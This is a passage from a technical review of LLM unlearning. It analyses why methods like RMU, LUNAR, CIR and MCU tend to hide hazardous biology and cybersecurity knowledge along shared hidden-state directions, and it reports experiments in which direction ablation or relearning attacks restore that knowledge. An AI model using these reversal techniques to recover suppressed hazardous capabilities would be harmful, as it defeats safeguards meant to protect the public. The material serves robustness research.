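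For example, suppose the target is (6, 0, 0) and there are two forget states, one from a question about France and one from a question about Spain.

| Change | France | Spain | Mean term | Spread term | Cosine between the two states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 1, 3) | 44 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Add (6, −2, −2) to both | (6, 1, −1) | (6, −1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Move both to the target | (6, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

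Adding the same vector to both states removes 96% of the loss. The difference between the states is still (0, 2, −2), so everything that distinguished the two questions remains, though the next normalization roughly halves that difference. To remove the last 4%, training has to move the two states differently.

*Forget What Comes Next* tries to make hidden states on forget text statistically independent of the next token, and measures the remaining dependence with HSIC. It proves that HSIC is at most a constant times RMU's forget loss, so a small loss guarantees weak dependence. The proof holds for any target vector, including the average hidden state, where the mean term is zero. A small spread term is therefore enough for the guarantee. Adding the same vector to every state doesn't change how much the states depend on the next token, but later layers may no longer use the shifted states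 properly.

Collapsing the spread completely goes further than forgetting requires. In the paper's example, the model should forget that an invented author's father was a florist and her mother a game developer. If both questions lead to the same hidden state, the later layers have to produce the same answer to both. Forgetting requires only independence, which would also allow two different wrong occupations.

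### How much of RMU one direction explains

In a 2024 post, Arditi and Chughtai described RMU's "junk" vector. They estimated its direction as the average difference between the hidden states of Zephyr-7B and its RMU version on hazardous prompts. According to *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), they suggested that RMU works partly by detecting harmful prompts and then adding the vector, so the shift would depend on whether the model detects a harmful prompt.

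Removing the direction restored about 71% of the accuracy lost to RMU on hazardous biology questions and about 45% on cybersecurity. Arditi and Chughtai called the part of the loss that this reversed shallow unlearning and the rest deep unlearning. They suspected that deep unlearning came from neurons that used to help answer hazardous questions and now write junk instead. Removing the junk wouldn't restore their original contribution. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

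Farrell and colleagues also found that gemma-2b-it chose option "A" on 62% of the biology questions after RMU, compared with 25% before, as if the question hardly mattered. This is consistent with a shared vector.

Most recently, duahaulaplanh (2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2B with one direction for both topics, in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, a blog post drawn from an undergraduate thesis.

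| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | 34.9% | 49.7% |
| RMU | 25.6% | 26.8% | 43.4% |
| RMU without the shared direction | 50.6% | 32.2% | 47.3% |
| RMU without a random direction | 25.2% | 26.7% | 43.7% |

The post reports a recovery of 74.2% for biology and 65.8% for cybersecurity, but the accuracies it lists give 75% and 66%. The random direction made almost no difference, so the effect is specific to the junk direction. The cybersecurity figure is less reliable because RMU had lowered that score by only 8 points.

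The directions for biology and cybersecurity were also very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers. duahaulaplanh concludes that the model relies on one shared mechanism for both topics. But the post's version of the RMU loss uses a single target vector for all harmful text, which could have produced the similarity.

The MMLU column shows that the switch is imperfect. RMU lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 6.4 points, and removing the shared direction restored 4.0 of them, so the shift must also have affected ordinary questions. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports a related pattern in unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. These models' activations at one layer differed from the original model's along the main direction of variation, even on MMLU prompts unrelated to the forget set.

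duahaulaplanh also looked at what produces the junk direction, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. In the original model, the features that contributed most concerned things like programming and statistics. In the RMU model, they included words related to infectious diseases and terms from medical imaging. A switched shift would need something like this, because the network has to recognize biology before it can add the vector only there. So RMU seems to use part of the model's knowledge of a subject to hide the rest.

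### Directions that designers choose

RMU pushes states toward a random direction. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, chose a meaningful one instead. They averaged a model's activations over the forget set and over reference prompts that the model already declines to answer. The difference is their "unlearning vector":

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} a(x).$$

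Here $a(x)$ is the output of an MLP block, not the coefficient that scales a shift. The reference prompts were either harmful requests or 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. Training moves each forget activation toward $a(x) + r$ and keeps the retain activations where they were.

LUNAR usually trains just one matrix, the last one in a single MLP block. Everything before that matrix is frozen, so fitting it is a linear regression with an exact solution:

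$$\widehat W = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top A.$$

$H$ contains the inputs to the matrix for all forget and retain tokens, $A$ contains the target outputs, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse numerically stable. A matrix can't add $r$ to one set of inputs and leave the others unchanged unless some linear function of the inputs separates the two sets. LUNAR can therefore shift the forget set without shifting the retain set only to the extent that the frozen layers already separate them linearly.

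LUNAR changes only the mean of the forget activations. It adds the same vector $r$ to each one, so the targets have the same spread as the original activations. If training fitted the targets perfectly, subtracting $r$ would restore the block's original output. In practice, subtracting $r$ recovered very little on a benchmark of invented contracts. The word overlap between the models' replies and the forgotten answers, where 1 is full overlap, was 0 for Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B and 0.16 for Qwen2-7B. Shen and colleagues think this is because training never reaches zero loss and a fact needs a more precise hidden state than a refusal does. Another possibility is that subtracting $r$ garbled the replies, which would also produce low overlap.

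LUNAR's refusals read well. When asked for the effective date of a contract between two invented companies, the LUNAR model replied that it couldn't determine the date. The models trained with gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) made up dates, and so did a model retrained without the contract. Shen and colleagues' main score is best when an answer has no overlap with the forgotten one, so LUNAR scored 7.8 on Llama2-7B and the retrained model 34.1 (lower is better).

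*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and model to measure how closely the unlearned model's answers matched those of a retrained one. LUNAR's p-value was 0.08, where values near 1 mean that the test detects no difference between the two. LUNAR is good at making a model refuse, but a model that never saw the data behaves differently.

Kim and colleagues also question whether one layer is enough. They took the hidden state at a single layer of a model trained on all 200 TOFU authors and put it into a model trained on all but the 10 authors in the forget set. The second model's accuracy on the forget tokens rose from 61% to 100%, so the hidden state at that layer already determined the answer. The earliest layer where this worked varied widely between inputs. A shift added after that layer can hide the answer but can't stop the model from computing it.

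Farrell and colleagues shifted hidden states without training any weights. They picked sparse-autoencoder features that fire on biology text and set each one to a fixed negative value whenever it fired. On one biology question, removing the relevant feature's contribution by setting it to 0 had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct option a probability above 99%. Setting the feature to about −20, which pushed the state far in the opposite direction, made the model give a wrong option a probability above 99%. This looks more like moving the state somewhere unfamiliar than removing knowledge.

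It is less clear whether the choice of direction matters. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the chosen directions with random ones, unlearning got much worse on gemma-2-2b-it but no worse on gemma-2b-it.

### A shift that training finds by itself

RMU and LUNAR shift hidden states because their losses specify a shift. A loss that depends only on output probabilities could still cause a similar one. The clearest example comes from research on toxic language, not unlearning. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make GPT2-medium less toxic, training it on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences.

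They first trained a linear classifier to recognize toxic text from the hidden state. They then picked the 128 MLP output vectors closest in direction to the classifier's weights. The top ones raise the probability of different kinds of offensive words, such as swear words, insults and sexual terms. After DPO, the average toxicity score of the model's replies to provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the model's weights had barely moved, with every component keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic vectors were essentially unchanged.

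The hidden state had moved in a consistent direction, away from the region where the toxic neurons fire. Lee and colleagues call this movement an offset. They traced it to tiny changes in many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. If training shifts such a neuron's output vector slightly against the offset, the negative activation reverses the shift's direction, so the shift adds to the offset.

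The changes can add up because there are so many neurons. GPT2-medium has about 78,000 MLP neurons before layer 19, where Lee and colleagues measured the shift. Suppose each had an activation of −0.05 and training moved its output vector by just 0.001 against the offset. Together they would shift the hidden state by

$$78{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.001 = 3.9,$$

although no single weight had changed by more than 0.001. These numbers are invented, and real neurons vary a lot, but they show how a large shift can come from weights that look almost untouched.

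Most of these neurons are probably inactive on ordinary text too, so the offset may be closer to a constant shift than to one that appears only on certain inputs. Lee and colleagues measured the offset only on prompts that provoke toxic replies. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3, so any constant shift did little harm there.

The offset hid the toxic behaviour without removing it. After Lee and colleagues changed the input weights of seven toxic neurons, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

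Later evidence has weakened part of this explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested four models and found that lower activation of toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small changes in activation across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved the hidden state away from the toxic direction, while nearly all the others moved it toward that direction. These opposing changes largely cancelled, leaving a net shift that reduced toxicity.

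Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups. They say that setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations matches or beats DPO. Their results support this for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B the intervention reproduced about 94% and 85% of DPO's effect.

These results count against the idea that a few neurons do the work, but not necessarily against a shift along one direction. Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution along the toxic direction, so their analysis couldn't find a second direction if there was one. Their own baseline is a better test. Subtracting the toxic direction from the final layer, with a strength chosen to preserve language quality, achieved the following share of DPO's reduction in toxicity:

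- 50% on Mistral-7B
- 63% on Llama-3.1-8B
- 70% on GPT-2
- 94% on Gemma-2-2B.

A single direction can reproduce at least half of DPO's effect, but usually not all of it. Unlike GA and NPO, DPO trains toward a preferred answer, so unlearning losses may not produce the same kind of offset.

### How far a single direction holds

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared three methods on Zephyr-7B: RMU, NPO with a retain term, and DPO that trained the model to refuse hazardous questions. The table shows accuracy before and after they removed one direction per layer. The original model scored 64.4% on hazardous biology and 58.1% on MMLU.

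| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, directions removed | Share of lost accuracy that returned | MMLU, unlearned | MMLU, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 101% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.7% | 62% | 49.7% | 46.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 45% | 52.1% | 45.6% |

RMU fits this description very well. Using a single direction for the whole network restored accuracy to 54.2%, closing about 70% of the gap, which is close to Arditi and Chughtai's figure. Using a separate direction for each layer closed the whole gap. Much of what they called deep unlearning may therefore be the same shallow shift, in somewhat different directions at different layers. RMU's spread term should in principle destroy information, but this evidence suggests that training mostly reduced the mean term.

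For NPO, less than half of the lost accuracy returned, and MMLU fell by another 6.5 points. The model must have needed the directions that Łucki and colleagues removed to answer ordinary questions. This makes the 45% hard to interpret, because NPO may spread its changes over many directions, or the removal itself may have damaged the model and hidden knowledge that was still there. NPO's loss gives training no target vector, so there is less reason to expect a single direction. DPO falls between RMU and NPO, which roughly agrees with the toxicity results.

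This contrast comes from one model and one version of each method, so the NPO figure in particular could be quite different with another model or version. The scores also all come from multiple-choice questions, and a model could get better at choosing the right letter while its written answers remained incoherent.

None of these experiments tested plain GA. Models that collapse under GA sometimes repeat one word, such as "always", whatever the question. A constant shift in the hidden states might cause this, but a higher score for that word in the unembedding would produce the same output without moving the hidden states.

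## Why forget gradients point at shared directions

Training can hide many forget texts by moving their hidden states along one direction, even when the loss doesn't specify a direction. This happens partly because a weight update that suppresses one fact also affects every other fact that enters the same weight matrix with a similar activation. Over a whole forget set, the updates add up mostly along the directions the facts share.

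### One update, many facts

A linear layer multiplies an input activation $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output $y = Wa$. The output gradient $g = \partial \ell / \partial y$ gives the rate at which the loss $\ell$ changes with each entry of the output. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}a_j$, so its gradient is $g_i a_j$. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the matrix by an outer product:

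$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^\top.$$

If another text has the activation $a'$ at this layer, its output changes by

$$\Delta W\, a' = -\eta\,(a \cdot a')\, g.$$

The step moves every text's output along the same vector $g$. The distance depends on the dot product between that text's activation and the activation of the text the step was meant to suppress.

For example, suppose the activations for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" have a shared part of squared length 9, which represents the sentence pattern and the request for a capital. Each also has a part of squared length 1 for its country, and these two parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The France activation's dot product with itself is 9 + 1 = 10, and its dot product with the Spain activation is 9. Suppressing "Paris" therefore changes the output for Spain 90% as much as the output for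 France.

The effect on the probability of "Madrid" also depends on the Spanish fact's own output gradient $g'$:

$$\Delta \ell' \approx -\eta\,(g \cdot g')(a \cdot a').$$

This is the dot product of the two facts' weight gradients, multiplied by $-\eta$. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) applies the same rule to a whole network to predict how a training step on one example affects the loss on another.

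The 84% that Sondej and Yang reported is the cosine similarity between the two facts' updates in Llama-3.2-1B. The follow-up paper, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), explains that it comes from a single forward and backward pass, without any unlearning. It therefore predicts the effect of a first small step and doesn't measure lost accuracy on questions about Spain. If the two gradients are equally long, the cosine is the ratio between the step's effects on the two facts. The example's 90% is close to 84% only because of the numbers chosen.

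Sondej and Yang compared the update for the French sentence with the updates for many others:

| Other text | Similarity to the update for "The capital of France is Paris" |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The French fact in German | 54% |
| The French fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The French fact in Russian | 16% |
| The French fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
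| The library is quiet | −1% |

The gradient for a different fact in the same English sentence pattern is about twenty times as similar to the forget gradient as the gradient for the same fact in Portuguese. The update depends much more on the wording than on the link between France and Paris, which is the only thing that unlearning should remove.

### Adding up a whole forget set

Suppose the forget set has $n$ facts, each with the same shared part $s$ and its own specific part $p_i$. If they all have the same output gradient, the combined update is

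$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\,\Big(n\,s + \sum_i p_i\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

The shared part of the combined update grows in proportion to $n$, so its squared length is $9n^2$. The specific parts are perpendicular to one another, so the squared length of their sum is only $n$. With 100 facts, the squared lengths are 90,000 and 100. A fact in the forget set has an overlap of 901 with the combined update, and a fact outside the set with the same shared part has an overlap of 900. Combining the 100 facts therefore raises the spillover from 90% to 99.9%.

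Real output gradients differ across facts because each fact has a different answer. But like activations, they can be split into shared and specific parts, which gives four products. The squared length of the product of the two shared parts grows with $n^2$, while the squared lengths of the other three grow with $n$. Sondej and Yang observed that activations were very similar across facts, and output gradients somewhat less so. So the shared product is probably large in practice.

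This also means that a small update along the shared direction has a large effect. An update of length 1 along it changes each forget fact's output by 3 units, or 300 in total. An update of length 1 built only from the specific parts changes each output by 0.1, or 10 in total. The shared update's effect is 30 times as large, and this advantage grows with the square root of $n$. The shared update also changes the output for every outside fact with the same shared part by 3 units, while the specific update doesn't affect those outputs. Training may never use the specific parts, since the gradient of a loss such as negative preference optimization (NPO) may already have faded by the time the shared update has lowered the forget-set probabilities.

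### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of why relearning reverses unlearning so easily in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They applied principal component analysis to the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set. This method finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in decreasing order of $\sigma_k^2$, the variance of the activations along $v_k$. The first few directions, called the dominant components, held most of the variance, and the rest, the minor components, formed a long tail.

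The shared part in the example is identical in every text, so it has no variance and would appear in the average activation but not in any component. The dominant components capture features that many texts have to different degrees. Both research groups therefore treat the average as an extra component and remove it along with the dominant ones.

For each component, Xiao and colleagues compare the hidden state before unlearning ($h_o$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after relearning ($h_r$):

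$$\text{Change}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u - h_o, v_j\rangle|}, \qquad \text{Recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle}.$$

The change ratio is the share of the total movement along a component. The recovery ratio is 1 if relearning fully reverses that movement and 0 if it reverses none. After gradient ascent (GA), most of the change was along the dominant components, and their recovery ratios were often above 90%. Minor components changed little and recovered less. Their low recovery ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because dividing by a very small change gives an unstable ratio.

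Two theorems offer an explanation. The first is that unlearning moves hidden states furthest along the directions that already vary most:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle^2\big] \propto \sigma_k^2 + O(\tau^2),$$

where $\tau^2$ is a small noise term. A component with 100 times the variance should therefore move about ten times as far. The second theorem predicts recovery after $T_r$ relearning steps, for some positive constant $c$:

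$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}.$$

Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1, and relearning recovers 90% of the change along the first in ten steps. The formula then gives:

| Relearning steps | Recovery, variance 100 | Recovery, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2.3% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 21% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 90% |

The formula predicts only a delay, so a patient attacker would eventually recover the minor components too. Xiao and colleagues give a second argument for why this may not happen. Relearning averages gradients over a batch of $B$ texts, and the signal along a component exceeds the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{B\rho_k/(1-\rho_k)}$, where $\rho_k$ is the share of the variance along the component that texts on the same topic have in common. With 16 texts, the factor is 12 when $\rho_k$ is 0.9 and 0.4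 when it is 0.01. They argue that $\rho_k$ is close to 1 for dominant components and close to 0 for minor ones, but they infer this from what the components seem to encode and report no measurements.

Both theorems assume that hidden states respond linearly to small weight changes:

$$h_\theta(x) \approx h_o(x) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta, \qquad J(x)J(x')^\top \approx \kappa I,$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the weights and $\kappa$ is the same for every pair of texts. The first part is reasonable for short training runs. The second is much stronger. For a single linear layer, $J(x)J(x')^\top$ is exactly $(a \cdot a')I$, so a constant $\kappa$ means that all pairs of texts overlap equally. Unlearning a fact about France would then move the hidden state for "The library is quiet" as much as the state for the fact about Madrid. Xiao and colleagues say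 that their conclusions survive moderate departures from this assumption, but it removes the differences in overlap that make some facts spill over and others not.

With overlap set aside, the first theorem depends entirely on the loss's gradients with respect to the hidden state varying most along the same directions as the activations. Xiao and colleagues argue that this holds for GA, NPO, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and Sondej and Yang's MLP loss. Their argument is weakest for RMU, because they treat its fixed target vector as small random noise. A random vector has components of similar average size along every direction, so a long one would spread much of the change evenly across them. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless report changes concentrated in the dominant components under RMU too, which the proof doesn't fully explain.

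### Removing common components from the update

Sondej and Yang did 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B with hazardous cybersecurity questions, varying the losses, the learning rates and the number of components removed. They recorded each run's accuracy when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning past that point, and then retrained every model on related facts. Retraining usually reversed the forgetting that came after the 0.1% mark, but it did not raise accuracy above its level at that mark.

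They conclude that relearning mainly repairs damaged general knowledge, which the attacker's texts also contain. The pattern is striking, but they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held. All 50 runs also used variants of their method, so the threshold may not apply to plain GA.

The method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), works directly on the outer product. For each MLP weight matrix, Sondej and Yang:

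- collect the input activations and output gradients on the forget set
- compute the average and the principal components of each
- remove the average direction and the leading components from every activation and gradient
- multiply the cleaned vectors to form the weight update.

They remove 24 activation components and 36 gradient components, and recompute them after each pass through the forget set because the components drift. Results barely changed with any number of components from 12 to 48. Removing only the average worked poorly.

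In the example, removing the shared part of the update leaves only the part specific to French, so the Spanish fact no longer changes. But the same step size now moves the French output by 1 unit instead of 10, so the step size has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. The weights then move 3.2 times as far as they would under the original update.

MUDMAN, an earlier method by Sondej and colleagues, filtered individual weights, applying the forget update only where it had the same sign as the retain update. Sondej and Yang later compared this kind of filter with one that removes whole rows and columns from the update, using "The capital of Italy is Rome" to identify the parts that would cause damage. Spillover onto a fact about Spain lay in stripes along rows and columns, as expected from an outer product, but the affected weights within each stripe differed between facts. Filtering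 whole rows and columns reduced the ratio of spillover to useful forgetting from 33% to 5%.

CIR reduced accuracy after relearning 30 times as much as the best baseline did on hazardous cybersecurity questions, and 80 times as much on biology questions. It was allowed to damage performance on ordinary text by only 0.1%, while the baselines were allowed up to 3%. The ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the baselines' lasting effect, which is the denominator, was close to zero. When Sondej and Yang let CIR do up to 1% damage, the result after relearning hardly improved.

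### Filtering the loss or the update

Xiao and colleagues' own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes dominant components from the loss instead. Before the loss compares hidden states, an operation $P$ removes the average direction and the top $K-1$ components. For the MLP loss, with $h$ and $h_o$ now standing for the current and original outputs, this gives

$$L_{\text{MCU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_t \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\langle P h(t),\, P h_o(t)\rangle}{\|P h_o(t)\|^2}\right)\right].$$

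The gradient with respect to $h$ is proportional to $P h_o$, so it has no dominant part. If unlearning is fragile because of dominant changes, MCU alone should help a lot.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous cybersecurity questions. Xiao and colleagues unlearned all the facts, retrained on 80% of them and tested accuracy on the other 20%. The original model scored 57.6%, and guessing gives 25%.

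| Method | Loss on ordinary text (original = 1) | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1.503 | 25.1% | 57.0% |
| NPO | 1.578 | 23.9% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 1.207 | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 1.202 | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 1.006 | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 1.006 | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP loss | 1.132 | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP loss + MCU | 1.105 | 26.0% | 52.0% |
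| MLP loss + CIR | 1.001 | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP loss + CIR + MCU | 1.001 | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points for RMU and 3.8 points for the MLP loss, while CIR alone lowered it by 18.6 points for the MLP loss. On biology, accuracy for the MLP loss fell from 58.8% to 57.5% with MCU and to 29.7% with CIR. RMU is an exception, because on cybersecurity CIR alone lowered its accuracy by only 4.1 points and adding MCU lowered it by another 7.2. On Years, a dataset of historical dates, MCU alone lowered RMU's accuracy by 9.4 points.

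Filtering the loss may do little because the weight update is an outer product, and the filter changes only one factor. MCU removes dominant components from the gradient $g$ at the layer's output, so the update becomes $-\eta\,(Pg)\,a^\top$, but the input activation $a$ still contains its shared part. In the example, the Spanish output would still receive 90% of the French change, but along a different vector. CIR removes common components from both $g$ and $a$.

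An ablation in *RepSelect* supports this explanation. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi computed common components from the weight gradient and tried removing them from only the activations, only the output gradients, or both. When the components came from the retain set, removing them from only the output gradients barely helped, and this was the only variant that didn't consistently beat an unfiltered update.

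The results also count against the theory in its original form. Xiao and colleagues found that hidden-state changes stayed concentrated in the dominant components even with CIR, yet relearning recovered much less. Dominant changes in the hidden states therefore don't by themselves make unlearning easy to reverse. Where the change occurs in the weights seems to matter more.

Xiao and colleagues offer a second analysis that fits this better. For a weight change that pairs input direction $i$ with output direction $j$, they estimate how quickly relearning would undo it:

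$$e_{ij}(T_r) \approx e^{-\eta_r\,\alpha_i\,\beta_j\,T_r}\, e_{ij}(0).$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is what remains of the change, $\eta_r$ is the relearning step size, $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the attacker's activations use the input direction, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the attacker's output gradients use the output direction. If a filter leaves only directions where both factors are a tenth as large, relearning takes 100 times as long. CIR lowers both factors, whereas MCU acts only on the output side. Xiao and colleagues proposed this analysis to explain results they already knew. It assumes that the components CIR removes match the leading ones in the attacker's data.

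Measurements of the weights are consistent with this account. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi simulated a relearning attack on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how each weight update was distributed across the 400 leading forget-set components. Within those 400, the top 50 held 34% of the attacker's update and 33–41% of the updates from standard unlearning methods, compared with 12.5% for an even spread. For RepSelect, which dampens these directions in the update, the share was about 6%. The calculation leaves out thousands of other components, so these aren't shares of the full updates.

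MCU did help once CIR was in place, and two controls suggest that the gain is real. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions from the loss instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. Removing 32 middle-ranked components gave 36.9%, compared with 31.6% for the top ones. At checkpoints where the two methods had forgotten equally well, relearning brought accuracy back to 38.9% with CIR alone and 32.6% with CIR and MCU.

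Other results weaken the case that the gain comes specifically from minor components. Sharpness-aware minimization, a general technique that looks for weights where small changes have little effect, does not separate dominant from minor components. Combined with CIR, it reached 28.5% on cybersecurity, better than MCU, but did worse than MCU on biology. MCU's own biology result was 36.7% with $K = 2$ and 24.3% with $K = 4$, which suggests a lot of noise. The test sets have only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 30 biology questions, and the tables give one value per setting.

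### Are shared directions cheap once retain damage counts?

Changing a shared direction takes only a small change to the weights, but it also changes the output for retain texts. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that where forget and retain gradients strongly conflict along one direction of an update, any change that improves one objective worsens the other. *How Hard Can It Be?* similarly uses the dot product of the two gradients to derive the minimum harm to retain performance for a given amount of forgetting. A retain term can therefore push against the forget term along the same direction. Sondej and Yang saw this in Circuit Breakers, where the retain term abruptly undid earlier forgetting partway through a run.

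The damage to retain outputs depends on how strongly the retain texts activate each direction. As with the scale of the logits, the damage from a small change grows with its square. In the example with 100 forget facts, an update of length 1 along the shared direction lowers the forget outputs by 300 units in total and changes each retain output by 3, for a squared change of 9. Suppose retain texts have an average squared activation of $r$ along the specific directions. A specific update of length $3/\sqrt{r}$ then does the same damage and lowers the forget outputs by $30/\sqrt{r}$ in total. This is more than the shared update achieves only if $r$ is below 0.01. With a single forget fact, $r$ only has to be below 1. Large forget sets can therefore favor shared directions even after accounting for the retain damage.

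Sondej, Yang and Mahdi give the general solution. The update that lowers the forget loss most for a fixed amount of retain damage is approximately

$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\,\nabla_W L\;\Sigma_a^{-1},$$

where $L$ is the forget loss, and $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances of activations and output gradients on the retain set. Each direction of the forget gradient is in effect divided by its retain variance, so the best update shrinks the shared directions without removing them completely. A variant of RepSelect based on this formula was among the best in every combination of model and dataset they tested.

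Their measurements of the components are harder to interpret. For MLP activations at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, with hazardous biology as the forget set, they report the following shares of total variance:

| Components, ranked by forget-set variance | Forget set | Retain set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
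| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

The ratio is highest for the top ten components, which is evidence against their conclusion that the top components contain content shared with the retain set and the bottom ones are specific to the forget set. The top ten seem to capture the general topic, with words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", which is more common in the forget set than in ordinary biology text. But retain activations also vary more along each top component (0.45% of their variance per component, compared with 0.04% in the last row), so a change of a given size does more damage there.

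Low-variance components can still achieve more forgetting together than the top components because there are so many of them, even though each is a worse choice on its own. As a rough calculation, suppose the squared forget gradient along each component is proportional to its forget variance. For a fixed amount of damage, the square of the forgetting that a group can achieve is then proportional to the sum of its components' ratios. That sum is 10 × 4.3 = 43 for the top ten components and about 100 × 1.4 = 140 for the last hundred.

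Sondej, Yang and Mahdi tested this more directly by restricting the unlearning update to one range of components at a time, under a fixed limit on the damage to Wikipedia text. Updates restricted to lower-variance ranges generally caused more forgetting, and the relearning attack reversed less of it. Unfiltered GA achieved little within the limit. In the main comparison on hazardous biology, the original model gave correct answers an average probability of 16.0% per token. NPO lowered this to 13.7% and RepSelect to 2.0%. Relearning raised it to 14.8% for NPO and 3.8% for RepSelect.

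For facts, then, updates along shared directions need little weight movement but do a lot of damage to other text. The results were different for harmful tendencies. When the task was to stop Llama-3.1-8B from giving advice on animal abuse, NPO lowered the probability of harmful answers from 15.6% to 12.4% within the same limit, and RepSelect lowered it to 12.8%. On Qwen3.5-9B, high-variance components gave more forgetting on this task at first, but relearning reversed more of it. A test run immediately after unlearning would therefore have made the shared directions look better.

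## Whether simplicity bias explains the preference

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to fit a loss with the simplest features or changes available. It may explain why unlearning so often ends in a change that many forget texts share. Researchers developed the idea for networks that learn a task from scratch, so applying it to unlearning requires deciding what makes an edit to a trained model simple.

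### Simple features and simple edits

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), by Shah and colleagues, made the idea precise. Their artificial inputs consisted of several blocks, and a classifier could predict the label from any one of them. They called a block simpler if a piecewise-linear classifier needed fewer linear pieces to reach the best possible accuracy on it. In one dataset, a single threshold was enough for the simplest block, while in the other blocks the two classes lay in alternating bands.

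After training the networks, they scrambled one kind of block at a time. Scrambling the simplest block reduced accuracy to chance. Scrambling all the complex blocks didn't affect accuracy, although any one of them was enough to predict the label. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and for several optimizers, and increasing the number of complex blocks didn't change it.

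*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews a wider literature in which networks learn simple functions before complex ones. A general definition is harder to find. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that nobody had rigorously defined a "feature", which is why earlier studies relied on constructed datasets. Their own definition covers networks with one hidden layer. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, connect simplicity with dimensions instead. The networks in their study compressed their internal representations while learning rules that were too simple for the data. (By "unlearning" they mean giving up such a rule, not removing a fact.)

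None of these definitions covers an edit to a language model. An edit could be simple because it changes few dimensions, moves the weights a short distance, or does the same thing to many inputs. It can be simple in one of these senses but not another. In the earlier example with the capitals of France and Spain, an update along the part of the activation that both questions share is simple in all three senses. An update along the part specific to France is also one-dimensional, but it has to move the weights three times as far to have the same effect on the French fact, and it doesn't affect the Spanish one. So an edit that changes few dimensions isn't necessarily degenerate.

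### An argument in four premises

The argument that training prefers degenerate edits has four premises:

1. Many different edits lower the forget loss.
2. Training takes the steepest of them first.
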